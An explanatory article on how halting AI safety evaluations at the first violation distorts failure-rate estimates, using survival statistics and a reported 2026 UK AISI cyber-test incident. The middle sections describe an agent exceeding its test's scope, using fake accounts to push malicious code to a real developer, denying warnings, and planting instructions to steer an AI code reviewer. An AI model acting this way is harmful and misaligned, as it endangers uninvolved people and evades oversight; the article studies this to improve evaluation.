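# How halting evaluations at the first failure distorts what we learn

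## What does it mean to stop at the first failure, and why do evaluators do it?

A safety evaluation gives an AI system tasks and records whether it does anything harmful or forbidden while working on them. The system is often an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many evaluators stop the test as soon as the agent does something seriously wrong. They usually have good reasons, but stopping early limits what they can learn, because nobody sees what the agent would have done next.

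Suppose an evaluator gives an agent ten runs of up to 50 tool calls each and ends a run at the first severe violation. Four runs end that way, at calls 3, 11, 18 and 40, and the other six reach call 50 without a violation. The log then holds 372 tool calls, including those leading up to each violation, but lacks the 128 calls that the four halted runs never made. After its violation at call 3, the agent might have gone back to its task and behaved well for the remaining 47 calls, or it might have broken a rule at every one of them, and the log would look the same in both cases.

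### Ending a run, a search or a programme

A halting rule defines the event that ends testing. It can end a single run, as in the illustration, without affecting the others. In red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, it can end the search once one attack works. It can also suspend a whole test programme, including runs in which nothing has gone wrong and runs that have not begun.

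Evaluators usually end a run to prevent real harm. An agent with live internet access can affect people outside the test. When this happened to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, staff terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure that operators can stop a test when they need to. Developers monitor their own agents for the same reason. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring that let staff intervene before an incident escalates.

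Some researchers build the stop into the design of the test. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), each agent has up to twenty steps, and its part in the episode ends at its first "claim". A claim is not a severe violation, but the data have the same form as in the illustration, with either a step at which the event occurred or twenty steps without it. By contrast, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a protocol that judges safety from the recorded trace only after the agent's run is over, so the safety check cannot cut the run short.

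A search for attacks has a narrower aim. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes an automated attacker that writes a new message at each turn, pressuring the target agent based on what has happened so far. A simulated environment answers the agent's tool calls, a judge rules on the episode as a whole, and the exchange has a maximum length. If a tester uses a loop like this only to find out whether a weakness exists, one success is enough. The developer has to fix the weakness, and ten more successes against the same target would cost money without changing that decision.

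*BARC-Bench* (2026) applies a similar standard to ordinary use. The benchmark is a fixed set of harmless-looking requests that an agent may be unable to fulfil without crossing a safety boundary. Each agent tries each task five times, and the task counts as safe only if all five tries are free of violations, on the grounds that "even one violation can be very damaging". A violation on the first try therefore settles the score for that task, so an evaluator who wanted only this score could skip the other four tries, though the benchmark's design calls for all five.

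In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also accept that a safety analysis may need only a small number of identified incidents, and give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. It is reasonable to accept a few incidents as proof that the agent sometimes does this, but a company can't tell from them whether to expect one deletion a year or one a day.

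Evaluators also have a financial reason to stop. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's run can extend to thousands of steps, and in the illustration the halting rule saves about a quarter of the planned calls. But evaluators can save money without stopping at a failure. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and ends it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. It therefore does not systematically end observation just when the agent has begun to misbehave.

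Suspending a programme is the bluntest of these measures. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident, and announced on 1 October 2026 that it could resume most evaluation activity. During the pause, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

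OpenAI also stopped work. Techzine's *OpenAI slows down AI development after ‘Hugging Face’ incident*, citing Reuters, reported that the company suspended model evaluations for two weeks after an agent escaped its isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape may not have been the only cause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause in training and reports that OpenAI had separately judged an unreleased model, Astra, to pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which the company's own policy required it to pause development. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In a statement on cyber evaluations by outside testers, OpenAI also promised to review how it sets expectations for when those tests should stop.

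### Runs, attempts and the survival curve

We need a few definitions to say exactly what a halt removes. A *run* is one execution of an evaluation, made up of successive attempts. An *attempt* is whatever the evaluator counts as one opportunity to fail, such as a response, a turn of a conversation or a tool call. The *budget*, written K, is the maximum number of attempts in a run, which is 50 in the illustration. The *exposure* is the number of attempts the system actually made, which in the illustration is 372 rather than 500.

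A *failure* is any event that the evaluation counts as bad behaviour, and a *severe violation* is a failure serious enough to trigger the halting rule. In the illustration, every failure counted is a severe violation. In a real log, lesser failures may come before the one that ends the run.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent carried out, not ones that it only proposed or that a safeguard blocked. Under that rule, a better safeguard can delay the first recorded failure, or keep any from being recorded, even if the agent's inclinations stay the same.

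Let T be the number of the attempt at which a run first fails. The branch of statistics that studies such waiting times is survival analysis, which grew up around deaths and mechanical breakdowns, and it describes T in two linked ways. The *survival curve* S(k) is the probability that a run gets through its first k attempts without failing. The *per-attempt failure rate* h(k), which statisticians call the hazard, is the probability of failing at attempt k, given that the run has reached attempt k without failing. To survive k attempts, a run has to survive each one in turn:

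S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

The *share of runs that fail* within the budget is what remains, 1 − S(K).

In the illustration, ten runs reach call 3 and one fails there, so the estimated failure rate is 1/10. Nine runs reach call 11 and one fails, which gives 1/9. The rate is 1/8 at call 18, 1/7 at call 40, and zero at every other call. Multiplying the chances of surviving each of these four calls gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/10, which matches the share of runs that finished. This product is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard way to draw a survival curve from data.

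The rates jump between zero and 1/7 mostly because there are so few runs. If the true rate is the same at every call, the best estimate pools all the calls, which gives four violations in 372, or about 1.1% per call. An agent with that rate would fail in about 42% of fifty-call runs, close to the 40% in the log. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as about 1% per call or about 40% per run, so readers need to know which rate a results table shows.

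Published metrics come in both forms. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines a violation rate as an average over runs. It also defines a rate of human interventions per step, which divides total interventions by total steps and so uses exposure as its denominator.

### What the halt cuts off

A value is *right-censored* when the observer knows only that it exceeds the point at which observation ended. The six runs that reached call 50 have right-censored failure times, because the log doesn't show whether each would have failed at some later call or never.

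Real results show the same effect. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measured how long a language model stayed consistent while a simulated or scripted opponent pressed it over several rounds of conversation.

The riskiest quarter of the conversations, ranked by how far they had drifted, had a median survival of 4.2 rounds. The median for the low-risk group is given as "7.8+" because the conversations reached their maximum length before the researchers could see how long the model would have lasted.

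A fixed budget is a fairly harmless cause of censoring because the evaluator sets the limit before the run starts, so it cannot depend on how the run is going. That independence is lost when an operator stops a run because the agent looks close to misbehaving. Runs that end because the agent finishes its task or hits a timeout raise other difficulties.

The failure times of the halted runs are not censored. The evaluator knows that the first violation came at call 3, 11, 18 or 40, and letting the runs continue would not have changed those numbers. But because the runs were halted, the evaluator doesn't know how many failures would have followed, what kind they would have been or how severe. When a run reaches its budget without a violation, the evaluator knows that it had no failures within the budget, but not when it would first have failed.

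If the run that stopped at call 3 had continued to call 50, it would have contained between 1 and 48 violations. Across all ten runs, the total would be between 4 and 132. We can't narrow that range from the log without assuming something about how agents behave after a first violation.

Kirgis and colleagues object that a pass-or-fail result discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind it. An evaluator can keep those in full logs, but the logs can't show the calls an agent might have made if the evaluation had continued past the first failure.

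Suspending a whole programme censors more data. Suppose the ten agents in the illustration had worked in parallel, one call at a time, and the evaluator had shut everything down at the first violation, on call 3. The log would hold thirty calls and one violation, and the evaluator would know only that the other nine runs had lasted beyond call 3.

*Truncation* is a different problem, and a worse one for the reader of a report. A censored run stays in the data with an incomplete value, whereas a truncated run never enters the data. Suppose the evaluator shares incident reports from the four halted runs but omits the other six runs, which lasted all fifty calls. The reader sees first violations at calls 3, 11, 18 and 40, an average of 18, and may well conclude that the agent tends to fail by about the twentieth call. Any collection of incidents carries this risk unless it includes the number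 and length of the runs the evaluators searched.

People who use evaluation results want to know different things, and halted runs are more useful to some of them than to others. The last column of this table uses the invented numbers from the illustration.

| Question | Quantity | What the ten halted runs give |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system fail at all in a run? | Share of runs that fail | 4 of 10 |
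| How often does it fail per attempt? | Per-attempt failure rate | 4 in 372, up to the first violation only |
| How many failures would a full run contain? | Mean number of failures in K attempts | Somewhere from 0.4 to 13.2 |
| How bad would the worst failure be? | Highest severity in K attempts | In a halted run, at least as bad as the first violation, with no upper limit |

Even the first row holds only for the budget used. The share of runs that fail can only stay level or rise as K grows, because a longer run keeps all the earlier chances to fail and adds new ones. So "fails in 40% of runs" means little without the number of attempts per run. AISI found in 2026 that raising the caps on agents' computing power also changed their measured capability.

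The rate in the second row, 4 in 372, describes only an agent that has not yet committed a violation. An agent that has just committed one may be more likely to commit another, for instance because it is pursuing a forbidden plan that takes several steps. It may also be less likely to, if the violation got it what it needed. Runs that end at the first violation contain no evidence either way.

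## What would the UK's July 2026 cyber tests have missed if each run had stopped at its first violation?

The July 2026 incident at AISI gives a rare chance to work out what stopping at the first violation would have missed, because the agents misbehaved for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models across 122 runs. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent tries to break into, in this case to retrieve protected data. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

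AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for these runs, but on the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff then found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Over the following days they reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and manual analysis, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only by invitation, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

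### Counting again with a stop at the first action

If a perfect monitor had ended each run at its first unsanctioned action, and nothing else had changed, it would have stopped ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The tenth failing run was by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs that failed | Actions found | Most that a first-action stop could have recorded |
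|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 1 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 10 |

Stopping each run at its first violation would not change the share of runs that fail, since every failing run would still reach its first failure. The number of recorded actions would fall from 19 to at most ten. For Mythos 5, the mean would drop from 0.40 actions per run to 0.21. A reader who mistook the shortened logs for complete ones would conclude that an agent that misbehaves does so only once.

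Stopping each run at its first violation would hardly have changed the comparison between the two models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that 17 against 2 is "a count, not a rate", and that AISI had not established that the two models faced matching conditions. Dividing by the number of runs gives a rate, and Mythos 5 then has about seven times as many actions per run as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether we count all the actions or only the first in each run. But the conditions may still have differed, and one failing run is very little evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol.

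Stopping at the first violation keeps the share of failing runs accurate only if the event that stops a run is the one the evaluator is counting. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in ten runs a configuration error gave Mythos 5 instructions that put the intended route to the solution off limits, and that it tried to attack that route in seven of them. Mythos 5 also acted on the live internet in ten runs, but that is a different set, which may overlap with the first. If AISI had treated an attack on the forbidden route as a violation and ended the run there, those seven runs would have stopped inside the simulated network. Any that would otherwise have gone on to target real people would have been counted as free of internet misconduct.

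### The gravest run

AISI cautions that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how that activity began. The agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and it looked for a project that the machine might be downloading software from. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

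The agent got around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code with a genuine bug fix, and wrote to the maintainer urging approval. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second identity to vouch for its own work. According to The Hacker News, the whole effort took 34 hours and involved three versions of the malicious code, each replacing one that somebody had caught. The maintainer never accepted any of them.

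What AISI would have missed by stopping at the first violation depends on what counted as a violation. If the rule had covered any deceptive act outside the test, the run would probably have ended when the agent created an account under a false identity, and AISI would have had a record of an agent breaking a website's rules. If the rule had covered only attacks, the run would have continued until the agent submitted the code. AISI would then have known about the attempted attack, but not how the agent behaved after someone caught it.

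Much of the evidence of deception comes from after the first violation. AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. The agent could vouch for its code only after submitting it, and could deny a warning only after someone had given it. In a sequence like this, the worst behaviour can't come first, so stopping at the first violation systematically removes it, which is a problem for any estimate of severity.

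Even the full log may not show the worst the agent would have done. XenoSpectrum reports that the run ended because the agent reached its token limit, the cap on how much text it could process. AISI found that the agent had considered taking on a new identity to continue.

For the other eight Mythos 5 runs, XenoSpectrum gives totals by type of behaviour. In six, the agent repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would steer the reviewer. At least three of the eight runs must therefore have contained both behaviours, and stopping at the first would have hidden the other. The totals don't give the order, so they don't show whether the first violation in each run was also the worst. They also don't match AISI's 19 actions one for one, because AISI counted only actions on the live internet.

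If each of the other eight runs contributed at least one of Mythos 5's 17 actions, the gravest run contributed at most nine. If it contributed nine, all eight actions lost by stopping each run at its first action would have come from this run.

A per-attempt failure rate is harder to recover. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that the 122 runs comprised more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. Across all runs, this works out to one catalogued action per 11,000 messages, but that figure combines seven models and includes everything the agents did after their first violation. Calculating the rate under a first-action stop would require each model's message count, with failing runs counted only up to their first violation.

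### Agents that used what earlier agents had left

The recount treats the runs as separate experiments, although they influenced one another. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but they could all access the public internet. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created. Later agents found and used this material. Agents could create a lot of it. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes a separate run in which Mythos 5 created 145 public code repositories.

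Statisticians call this interference, and it affects the recount in two ways. First, it makes the estimate less precise. If the 43 Mythos 5 runs had been independent, nine failures would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% for the share of runs that fail. Runs that copy each other provide less information, so a standard correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group that share material and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With invented values of m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large, and 43 runs give about as much information as 20 independent ones.

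Interference also means that stopping one run can change what happens in another. Suppose three of the nine failing runs failed only because their agents came across accounts that an earlier agent had left. If a monitor had stopped the earlier agent before it created those accounts, six of the 43 runs would have failed instead of nine, lowering the share from 21% to 14%. If creating the accounts was the earlier agent's first violation, a monitor that reacted only afterwards would have left them online. AISI later had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Ten of the 122 runs failed when agents could find each other's material, and we can't tell how many would have failed without it.

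### The halt that did happen

AISI's shutdown on 28 July also ended runs in which nothing had gone wrong, so some of the 112 runs without an unsanctioned action may have had none only because staff cut them short. AISI's public post doesn't give the number of runs in progress at the shutdown. Ten of the 122 runs included an unsanctioned action, and that count could have been higher, but not lower, if all of them had run to full length.

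The alert came from one agent's network traffic, so it had little to do with how most of the other runs were going, and cutting those runs off was nearly as harmless as stopping them at a fixed budget. The exceptions are runs whose agents were using material from the agent that triggered the alert.

The halt also shows that the recount's assumption is narrow. Staff suspended everything after finding a single malicious code submission. If a live monitor had caught the first violation on 25 July and staff had reacted the same way, AISI might have had one failing run, some unfinished runs and others that never began. If staff had ended only the offending runs and let the rest finish, the total might have been higher than ten.

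Ending the runs at the first sign of an attack would still have been right, however much data was lost. The maintainer and the other people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part in a test, and nobody could have known on 25 July that all the attempts would fail. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious happened to open it in an isolated environment, but somebody less careful might have run it on an ordinary computer. Stopping early might also have improved the data in one respect, by leaving less material for later agents to find.

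The first malicious submission alone would also have justified the changes AISI made afterwards. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI had also promised that its new real-time monitoring could flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happened. Flagging or blocking an action doesn't have to end the run, which matters for measurement as well as safety.

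AISI also looked for similar behaviour it might have missed in the past, scanning around 40,000 old transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That is about 100 messages per transcript, compared with some 1,700 per run in July. Agents had far fewer chances to fail in the older runs, so even finding no violations there would be weak evidence about runs as long as those in July.

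### Replaying the incident in simulation

AISI could study the later stages of the attack because it had the full transcript. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced the earlier part of the transcript with a summary, as the original evaluation had done when the transcript grew too long, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access answered its tool calls.

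With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 carried on attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. When asked separately about the same situation, it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person. But the further it got into the task, the more likely it was to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. An evaluator who had ended the run when the agent opened its first account would not have had this starting point, or a record of the real people's responses to base the simulation on.

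The same researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how far each attack progressed through five stages. The first stage was research on an outside target, and the last was an attempt to deliver malicious code. The first two stages had no effects beyond the test. All eight models frequently researched an outside target, but they differed greatly in what they did next. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. If the researchers had ended each run at the first stage, they would have seen much less difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5.

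Simulation is an imperfect way to learn what would have happened after a stop. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether better training or this suspicion explained the improvement. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, attempted delivery in 8% of samples but often reached its text limit, so the researchers note that its rate could have been higher in longer runs. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

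## How far off is the failure rate?

A failure rate estimated from a single halted run is too high on average. In the earlier illustration, one of the ten runs stopped when the agent failed at its third tool call. Using that run alone, we would estimate one failure every three calls, but all ten runs together had four failures in 372 calls, or one in 93. We can work out the average overestimate if we simplify the agent's behaviour.

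We assume that the agent has the same probability p of failing at every attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a failure doesn't change how the agent behaves afterwards. Real agents may break all of these assumptions, but the assumptions make halting as harmless as it could be, because the attempts that never happened would have had the same chance of failing as the ones that did. If an estimate is still wrong, the error comes from how it was calculated.

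### When the first failure comes

For the first failure to come at attempt k, so that T = k, the agent has to get through k − 1 attempts, each with probability 1 − p, and then fail:

P(T = k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) × p

Statisticians call this the geometric distribution, because each probability is a fixed multiple of the one before it. The probabilities shrink as k grows, so the first failure is more likely to come on the first attempt than on any other single attempt, however small p is.

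The average of T is 1/p, but most runs fail sooner because a few very long waits pull up the average. Random's *The Geometric Distribution*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, gives the example of a missile that fails on 2% of launches. The first failure comes at launch 50 on average, but the median is 35, and about a quarter of first failures come within 15 launches.

This distribution is memoryless, which means that an agent that has survived 40 attempts is exactly as likely to fail at the next one as an agent that has just started. Its survival doesn't show that it is safer or that it is "due" a failure. Random also proves the converse, that a memoryless waiting time must be geometric.

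### Why one run exaggerates

The obvious estimate of p from a single run is 1/T, one failure divided by the number of attempts it took. To find what this estimate averages over many such runs, we multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results:

average of 1/T = p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = p ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

The step to the logarithm uses a standard series. The first term in the brackets already accounts for the whole true rate, because the agent fails on its first attempt with probability p and the estimate is then 100%, which adds p to the average. The later terms therefore push the average estimate above the true rate.

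| True rate p | Average of 1/T | Times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.256 | 2.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.080 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 4.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 6.9 |

The exaggeration grows as failures become rarer, so it is worst for the safest agents. At p = 0.02, about 63% of runs give an estimate above the true rate, but the median estimate is 1/35, or 0.029, which is only about 1.4 times the true rate. The average is four times the true rate mainly because a few runs fail almost at once and produce estimates of 100%, 50% or 33%.

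T is an unbiased estimate of 1/p, the average number of attempts until a failure, but 1/T is a biased estimate of p. If two runs fail at attempts 25 and 75, the average wait is 50 attempts, which suggests a failure rate of 0.02. Averaging 1/25 and 1/75 instead gives about 0.027. An evaluator with several runs should therefore divide the total number of failures by the total number of attempts, rather than average the rates from each run.

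With only one run, no formula helps. Lengyel, in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*, shows that a single run allows just one unbiased estimate of p, which is 1 if the first attempt fails and 0 if it doesn't. The proof is short. Suppose the evaluator reports some number f(k) when the first failure comes at attempt k. The average report is then

p × [f(1) + f(2)(1 − p) + f(3)(1 − p)² + …]

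This equals p for every value of p only if the bracket always equals 1, which requires f(1) = 1 and f to be zero for every later attempt. The resulting reports would be right on average, but no individual report would be useful, because an evaluator following this rule would report a failure rate of zero whether the agent first failed at attempt 2 or at attempt 2,000.

### Counting until enough failures have happened

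The remedy dates back at least to *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), in which the geneticist Haldane considered how to estimate the frequency of a type of blood cell. If a researcher counts 1,000 cells and the type is common, the result might be 20%, give or take 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes need. If the type is rare, the same count might give 1%, give or take 0.31 points, and Haldane pointed out that this would not differ significantly from an estimate of 2%. A researcher who doesn't know roughly how common the cells are therefore can't choose a sensible sample size in advance.

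Haldane's answer was to fix the number of rare cells instead, and keep counting until that many have turned up. Statisticians call this inverse sampling. Evaluators who let each run continue until it fails are doing the same thing, with failures in place of rare cells. If m runs take S attempts in total, the unbiased estimate of the failure rate, which Haldane published in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), is

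(m − 1) / (S − 1)

The two subtractions come from improving a crude estimate of the failure rate, which is 1 if the first attempt fails and 0 otherwise. This estimate is unbiased but ignores every attempt after the first. If we lay all S attempts end to end, the last one must be a failure, because the evaluator stops there. The other S − 1 attempts contain m − 1 failures, and under the constant-rate assumption every arrangement of them is equally likely. The chance that the first attempt was one of the failures is therefore (m − 1)/(S − 1). Replacing the crude score with this chance keeps the estimate unbiased and removes most of the noise.

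The same reasoning explains why the formula is useless for one run. With m = 1, the attempts before the last contain no failures, so the estimate is zero unless the run failed on its first attempt, in which case the formula gives 0/0. Millard writes in *Estimate Probability Parameter of a Geometric Distribution*, the manual page for a statistics program, that users cannot choose the unbiased method when they have only one observation.

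Millard's example with more data shows how much the correction matters in small samples. The program simulates three runs at a true failure rate of 0.2, and they happen to fail at attempts 1, 2 and 3. Dividing three failures by six attempts gives a rate of 0.5, while the unbiased formula gives 2/5, or 0.4. Both are far too high because there are only three runs and they failed early. The unbiased formula removes systematic error, but an estimate from so few runs can still be far off by chance.

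Waiting for more failures makes the estimate less dependent on luck. Lengyel gives the standard error of Haldane's estimate as roughly p × √((1 − p)/(m − 2)), where p is the failure rate and m is the number of failures at which the evaluation stops. With 27 failures, the standard error is about a fifth of p, whether the agent fails once in fifty attempts or once in fifty thousand. This makes the method attractive for rare events, and *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reviews its use for estimating the probabilities of such events in computer simulations. However, rarer failures require more attempts. According to Random's *The Negative Binomial Distribution*, the average total is m/p, so 27 failures at a rate of one in a thousand would take about 27,000 attempts.

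Some runs reach the evaluation's budget without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the evaluator can still use the method by adding the attempts from those runs to the total and starting new runs until the planned number of failures has occurred. *Unbiased estimate for 1/p* (Gupta, 1967) cites a 1946 paper in which Girshick, Mosteller and Savage extended unbiased estimation to a wider class of stopping rules. Most evaluators, however, fix the number of runs, and then the main danger is dividing by the wrong number.

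### One hundred runs, several answers

Suppose a hypothetical agent fails at 2% of attempts, and an evaluator plans 100 runs of 50 attempts each, halting each run at its first failure. The probability that a run completes all 50 attempts without a failure is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so on average about 36 runs finish and 64 fail.

The agent has a 2% chance of failing each attempt, so 64 failures correspond to about 3,180 attempts. If the evaluator hadn't halted any runs, the agent would have made all 5,000 attempts and failed about 100 times. Those failures would have fallen in the same 64 runs, some of which would have contained two or more.

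An evaluator could calculate a "failure rate" from the halted runs in several ways, and only one of them is right:

| Calculation | Result | Compared with the true 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 failures ÷ 3,180 attempts made | 0.020 | Correct |
| 64 failures ÷ 5,000 attempts planned | 0.013 | About a third too low |
| 64 failures ÷ 1,360 attempts in the failed runs | 0.047 | 2.3 times too high |
| Average of 1/T over the 64 failed runs | 0.119 | 5.9 times too high |

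Dividing the number of failures by the number of attempts made (the exposure) works because each attempt was an opportunity to fail. With a fixed number of runs, this estimate is slightly biased, but in this example the bias is less than 1% of the rate. Halting raises the standard error from 10% of the rate with full runs to about 12%, because the evaluator sees 64 failures instead of 100.

Dividing by planned attempts makes the agent look safer than it is, because it counts 1,820 attempts that never took place as if the agent had behaved well in them. The evaluator may do this by accident, such as by multiplying the number of runs by the budget instead of counting attempts in the logs. The error is small when failures are rare. At p = 0.001 with the same budget, the estimate is only about 2% too low because halting removes few attempts.

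The error is severe when failures are frequent. Each halted run can contribute at most one failure, so dividing by planned attempts can never give more than 1/50, or 0.02, even for an agent that fails every time. An agent with a true rate of 0.1 would have an estimated rate of 0.0199, compared with 0.0127 for the agent in the example. It fails five times as often per attempt, but its estimated rate is only 1.6 times as high. Comparisons between models can therefore be wrong even if the evaluator makes the same mistake with both.

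Leaving out the runs that never failed has the opposite effect. These 36 runs account for about 1,820 attempts, so dropping them removes many successful attempts from the denominator. An evaluator can easily make this mistake by opening only the logs that a monitor has flagged. Averaging 1/T over the failed runs leaves out the same attempts and also exaggerates the rate when failures come early. In the ten-run illustration from the first section, that average would be 12.6%, nearly twelve times the pooled rate of 1.1%.

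When evaluations stop at the first failure, the same 100 runs can give a failure rate that is too high, too low, or almost right, depending on what the evaluator divides by.

### Converting between attempts and runs

Many evaluators avoid the problem by reporting the share of runs that fail, which in the example is 64%. Halting doesn't change this number, but the budget does. With a constant rate, the share of runs that fail within K attempts is

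F = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula to show how a larger budget of attempts can inflate apparent success. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak that works on 1% of attempts will work at least once in about 60% of searches that allow 90 attempts, even though its success rate per attempt hasn't changed.

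A reader who knows both the share and the budget can reverse the formula:

p = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/K)

For the 100 runs, 1 − 0.36^(1/50) gives 0.020, the correct rate, without any need for the attempt counts.

Comparing results from evaluations with different budgets can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose one evaluator reports that system A failed in 30% of runs, with 20 attempts per run, and another reports that system B failed in 50% of runs, with 100 attempts per run. B has the higher reported figure, but A fails more often per attempt, at about 1.8% compared with about 0.7% for B. If both had 50 attempts per run, A would fail in about 59% of runs and B in about 29%. These numbers are invented, but budgets in the literature differ by at least as much.

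Nguyen and colleagues found a reversal in real data when they compared two jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model. One method rewrites the request and could use up to 25 responses from the model. The other wraps the request in a fictional story and could use only one. The rewriting method led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 points when each method was allowed at most five responses. The researchers had also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the reversal isn't due to the number of responses alone. They caution that the simple formula may not hold for attacks that adapt to earlier refusals, or when some requests are harder than others.

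The conversion introduces a small bias of its own, because the estimated rate has some error and the formula is curved. Suppose an agent fails once in 24 separate attempts, and the evaluator wants to know how often it would fail at least once in eight. Putting 1/24 into the formula gives 29%. The evaluator can instead calculate the fraction of all possible groups of eight attempts that include the failure, which is 8/24, or 33%. This second method gives the right answer on average, while the first gives one that is too low. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses the second method, with 24 attempts per problem, to predict how often an AI model will solve mathematical problems if it can try repeatedly.

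However, the evaluator needs a fixed number of attempts that go ahead whatever happens, which a halting rule prevents. Lengyel calculates the bias under inverse sampling for the chance of failing at least once in two attempts. With p = 0.02 and ten failures, the true chance is 3.96%. Estimating p as m/S and converting it to a two-attempt chance gives a result that is about 0.4 percentage points too high on average. Starting from Haldane's estimate instead gives one that is only about 0.005 percentage points too low.

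An evaluator who only wants the share of runs that fail within the budget already used, or a smaller one, can simply count the runs that failed by that point. Converting the rate to a share is necessary only for a larger budget, and it assumes that the rate stays constant beyond the last observed attempt.

### What halted runs can check

We can use a set of halted runs to check whether the failure rate stays constant up to the first failure. In the 100-run example, we would expect about 40 failures in the first 25 attempts of each run and 24 in the last 25. Fewer runs are still going in the second half, so the number of attempts drops in proportion, from about 1,980 to about 1,200, and the rate is 2% in both halves. If an evaluator found a large difference between the two rates, the constant-rate model would be wrong. The agent might be changing as the run goes on, or some prompts might be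 harder than others.

A constant failure rate sometimes fits real failures well. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on 280 chains of twenty requests. For each of ten models, it estimated a single failure rate per request, counting only requests reached before any failure, and used that rate to predict the share of chains that would finish without a failure. The predictions ranged from 28.7% to 56.8%, and all ten were too high, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. A single rate per model therefore came close, although these failures were requests that the agent didn't complete correctly, not safety violations. Because every prediction was too high, the true failure rate may rise slightly along the chain.

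The failure rate varied widely within each chain, even though the average over all chains looked flat. When two models both failed somewhere in the same chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. Some requests were evidently much harder than others, and the average looked flat because these came at different points in different chains.

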